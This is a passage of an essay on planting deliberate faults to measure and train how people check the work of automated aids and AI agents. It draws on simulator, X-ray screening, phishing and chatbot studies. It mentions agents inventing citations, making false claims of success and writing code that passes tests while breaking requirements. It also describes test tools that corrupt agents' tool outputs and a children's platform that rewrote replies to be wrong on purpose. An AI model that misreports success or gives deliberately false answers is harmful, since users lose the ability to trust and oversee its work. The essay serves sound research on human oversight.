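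Another difficulty is that the work may contain real errors before anybody plants one. The chapter's own example is a short program for converting line endings in text files, which one of the chapter's authors used regularly and believed to be correct. The authors made altered copies and ran tests to see which would behave differently from the original. One test should have exposed a particular copy, but that copy and the original gave the same output because the original had the same fault.

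Pfleeger also describes a method that needs no planted faults. Two groups test the same program independently. If the first finds 25 faults, the second finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, then the first group found half of the second group's faults. If it also found half of all faults, the program has 50. Two colleagues could review an agent's work in the same way.

This method undercounts errors if there are some that neither reviewer can spot. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 noticeable errors and 50 that neither reviewer could spot. If each reviewer independently finds 30 of the noticeable ones, they will have about 18 in common. The estimate is then 30 × 30/18 = 50, which leaves out all the errors they couldn't spot. Planted faults could show that reviewers miss such errors, but only if whoever plants the faults thinks to include that kind.

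### Missed alarms in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether experiencing failures in training changes how people check. They recruited 24 engineering students for the Berlin spacecraft simulator and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand, then a second session learning to use the simulator's aid, which raised alarms and suggested diagnoses.

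The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check the system. For one group, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Without this feedback, they might not have known that they had missed any faults.

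All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Two missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
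| Omission error at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission error at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last two rows give overall figures because Bahner and colleagues found no difference between the groups. The first missed alarm made a large difference, but the groups were very small. The percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other.

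The warning-only group did almost as well as the other group at the second missed alarm. By then, these students had experienced a missed alarm during the task itself, and they seem to have learned much the same lesson from it. In this simulator, a missed alarm eventually became obvious because the readings moved far outside their normal range. An agent's wrong total may never become obvious in that way, so its user might keep making the mistake that 80% of the warned students made only once.

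Missed alarms did not teach students to doubt the aid's diagnoses, as about the same share of students in each group caught the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. That fits Reichenbach and colleagues' finding that students who had seen one early wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another.

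Bahner and colleagues see some good in this, because people should be able to trust two parts of an aid differently if one is less reliable than the other. But it also means that training has to include failures of every function, and an agent has many more functions than the Berlin aid. A user who has caught an agent inventing a citation may start checking citations and still accept its arithmetic.

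A later experiment on a similar simulator suggests that the lesson can even backfire. In it, 45 people trained with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

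The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to make omission and commission errors when using an imperfect aid. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students still missed the failures they had trained for, and training with failures did not reduce the other kind of error.

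### Rare targets in X-ray screening

Airport security has used planted faults for years. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb or gun in the bags they X-ray, so many airports use threat image projection, which superimposes a prerecorded image of a weapon on the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three benefits. Screeners see threats more often, they learn whether they caught them, and the airport can measure their performance.

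The first benefit matters because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

When targets are rare, people seem to become more willing to answer that nothing is there. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they find fewer targets and make fewer false alarms. They also decide faster that an image contains no target and look at fewer of the objects in it.

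If the same happens with agents, users will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its user's detection rate falls from 20% to 10% because errors are rarer. The failure rate the user sees drops from 2% to 0.5%, so the agent seems four times as reliable when it is only twice as reliable. This would happen even if the user checked as often as before. But nobody has shown that the effect carries over from glancing at images to reviewing long pieces of work.

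Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested several remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Most failed, but a brief period of retraining with common targets and full feedback worked. People then kept to a better standard for a while, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. Planting faults in short bursts might therefore work better for agent users than planting them constantly, and it would interrupt less of the real work.

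The remedy also produces more false alarms, because these people had become more willing to answer "yes" without getting better at telling targets from other objects. A false alarm means opening a harmless bag for a screener, and investigating or redoing correct work for an agent's user.

### Simulated phishing

Employers have tried planted faults on a much larger scale by sending staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks the link typically sees a short lesson. These exercises have most of the features that seemed to help in the laboratory, including a realistic setting and immediate feedback, but the benefits have been small.

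*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees failed later simulations only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people spent very little time on the lesson.

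*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) studied more than 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months. Lessons shown after employees clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resistant, and could even make them more likely to fall for later ones.

Several differences might explain why failures in training helped the Berlin students more. The students practiced one task for hours with an experimenter beside them, and the researchers tested them the same day. Employees get a simulated email between meetings, and the next one may come weeks later and look different. Work with an agent probably falls between the two. People use agents often and for related tasks, but they also use them to save time, which gives them a reason to click past a lesson about checking.

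The failure rate in a phishing exercise also depends on which email is sent. In the healthcare experiment, about 2% of people clicked on a link to update an email password, while about 31% clicked on a link about the organization's vacation policy. A security team could therefore produce a high or low failure rate by choosing the email, and a company could do the same by choosing which faults to plant in an agent's work.

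Lain and colleagues got more promising results from a button the company added for reporting suspicious emails. Employees as a group detected new phishing campaigns quickly and kept reporting over long periods. A similar button for agent errors could let one person who catches an error warn everyone who uses the agent for the same kind of task, but it would not help with errors that all of them miss.

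### Planted faults in AI output

Researchers have already planted faults in AI output, mostly to measure checking. They planted the silent defects in the coding experiment and the dangerous command in the Claude Code test. Participants in the coding experiment did better after seeing their first-round results, so the feedback may have changed their behavior, though practice could also explain the improvement.

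Other researchers plant faults to test software rather than people. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. Across five agent setups, agents passed an average of 9.2 out of ten tests when the fault affected how a tool ran, but only about 4.8 when it affected the quality of the data. A company that planted only tool failures would overestimate how well its agent handles faults.

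The tests a user relies on may need testing too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows a project whose operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project recreated specific failures on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. It still ended up with several backup monitors that checked whether intermediate steps had happened, but not whether a usable backup existed. Deliberately removing a backup would be a simple way to find out whether a monitor checks for the backup itself. For users who treat passing tests as proof, planting a fault that the tests should catch may be more useful than planting one in the agent's report.

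*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) used a similar approach to test how well a chatbot checks chemistry results. The chatbot received one correct set of laboratory results and five altered versions, each in a separate conversation. It noticed three of the five alterations at first, and the other two after the user said a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. But it also raised speculative concerns about the correct results. With only six conversations, the numbers matter less than the inclusion of a correct case. A test of human checking also needs a correct case to measure false alarms.

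### A classroom chatbot that was wrong on purpose

The clearest attempt to teach people with planted AI errors took place in workshops for children. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners from second grade to high school built their own chatbots on a platform designed to sometimes give wrong answers. The interface gave no sign of this, and students could not turn it off.

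Each time a student sent a message, a separate model graded the chatbot's saved instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the reply to be materially wrong while keeping its fluent style. The system stopped doing this once the student had improved the instructions enough. The number of errors each student encountered therefore depended on how well they had set up their chatbot.

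Ozturk and colleagues report that middle and high school students rated their own awareness of AI's false answers higher after workshops with planted errors than before. But the workshops also taught students about false answers directly, there was no control group, and the researchers don't report how many planted errors the students caught. The result can't show whether the planted errors helped or whether students became better at deciding which answers to trust.

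Planted errors can teach the wrong lesson. After the chatbot had given many false answers, one student added an instruction to "always double-check information" and found that it "helped a lot". The chatbot's displayed reasoning even mentioned double-checking. But the planted errors turned off when a student's instructions earned better grades, and the added instruction would have raised the grades by making the set more specific. The student may have concluded that telling an AI to check its work makes it accurate, when the errors had stopped because of the grades. In the experiments by Kaynar and by Kraishan, such instructions did little or nothing about wrong data from tools.

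Some students also kept building confident chatbots. They set confidence to 2.6 on average, on a scale where 2 was the default and 3 the maximum, and younger students set it higher than high school students did. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them check its answers.

No study has yet shown that planting faults keeps users' trust in LLM agents calibrated over time. The evidence that it might comes from other tasks and short experiments, and the results of the large phishing studies are discouraging.

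### Designing the faults

Anyone planting faults in an agent's work has to decide how many to use. Too few give a useless estimate of how well people check and leave errors rare enough to overlook, but too many waste time and make the work look unlike what the agent normally produces. The retraining result suggests concentrating the faults in short sessions, perhaps on past tasks with known answers, to keep them out of daily work.

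How realistic a planted fault seems depends on how it gets into the work. If somebody edits a finished report, the change may clash with the rest of the text, and users may learn to spot clumsy edits instead of agent errors. Lavinda's design called for altering a single fact and keeping the wording otherwise identical, but three of the five altered versions changed more than that. Testers can instead alter what the agent's tools return, as *AgentCheck* does, and let the agent write its own report, which should then read like its real mistakes. But the agent may notice the altered data or recover from it, so somebody has to confirm that the final report is wrong.

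The Berlin experiments make the choice of fault type especially important. If people learn only about the kind of failure they have experienced, a program for agent users should include wrong figures, missing data, false claims of success and code that passes its tests but breaks a requirement. It should favor the faults that do the most harm and that users are least likely to find on their own.

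Users also need to learn about each planted fault soon after they accept it. Otherwise, they will remember the task as another success, and the exercise will inflate their trust further. Prompt disclosure is easy because, unlike with real errors, somebody already knows where the planted faults are. A company that only wants to measure checking could wait until the end of a short test period, but it should still disclose every fault then.

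Finally, someone has to remove the planted fault before the work is used. Threat image projection is safe in this respect because the weapon exists only on the screen, and so was the Claude Code test, which changed only a prompt's text. A fault in a spreadsheet or a codebase is riskier. The safest arrangement is to keep the correct version, show the user an altered copy at the final review, and restore the original whatever the user decides. Planting a fault earlier gives the agent or a colleague time to build on it, and removing the fault would then leave its consequences in place.

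### Deception, wasted effort and too little trust

Planted faults deceive reviewers, at least for a while. A general announcement that some work will contain them makes the deception easier to defend and need not ruin the exercise. Bahner and colleagues warned every student that the aid might fail, and most of those who had only the warning still missed the first failure. But employees may reasonably object if their employer uses the results to judge them, especially since the score depends heavily on the choice of faults. People who fear a bad score also have a reason to flag everything.

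The effort can be worthwhile, but only if the agent makes enough real errors. Take the earlier case in which a check takes five minutes and finds half of all errors, and each missed error wastes five hours. Suppose planted faults lead a user to check 80 tasks in 100 instead of 40. The 40 extra checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the agent gets 10% of tasks wrong, the user catches two more real errors on average and saves 10 hours. If it gets 1% wrong, the extra checks save only one hour on average, and the user would have been better off checking less. Investigating the planted faults takes additional time.

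A company should know roughly how often its agent fails before it encourages people to check more, but it may need planted faults to find out. It could start with a small measurement exercise and move on to training only if the estimated failure rate is high.

Planted faults could also push trust below what the agent deserves. If an agent gets two tasks in 100 wrong and somebody plants faults in ten more, a user who finds all 12 and blames the agent will think it fails six times as often as it does. The remedy is to label the planted faults and leave them out of the agent's record, because a missed one is evidence about the user's checking, not the agent's reliability.

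Labeling the planted errors might not be enough, because people may still be warier of an agent whose work has fooled them, even if someone else was responsible. Conversely, a user who learns that the last three errors were all planted might decide that the agent itself hardly ever fails.

A better report would give users both numbers and the estimate that follows from them. In the 100-task example, it could show that the user caught four of the 20 planted faults and noticed two real errors, so there were probably about ten real errors in total, with a wide margin of error. The reminder in Enke's experiment gives some reason to hope this would help, but nobody has tested such a report on the users of an agent.
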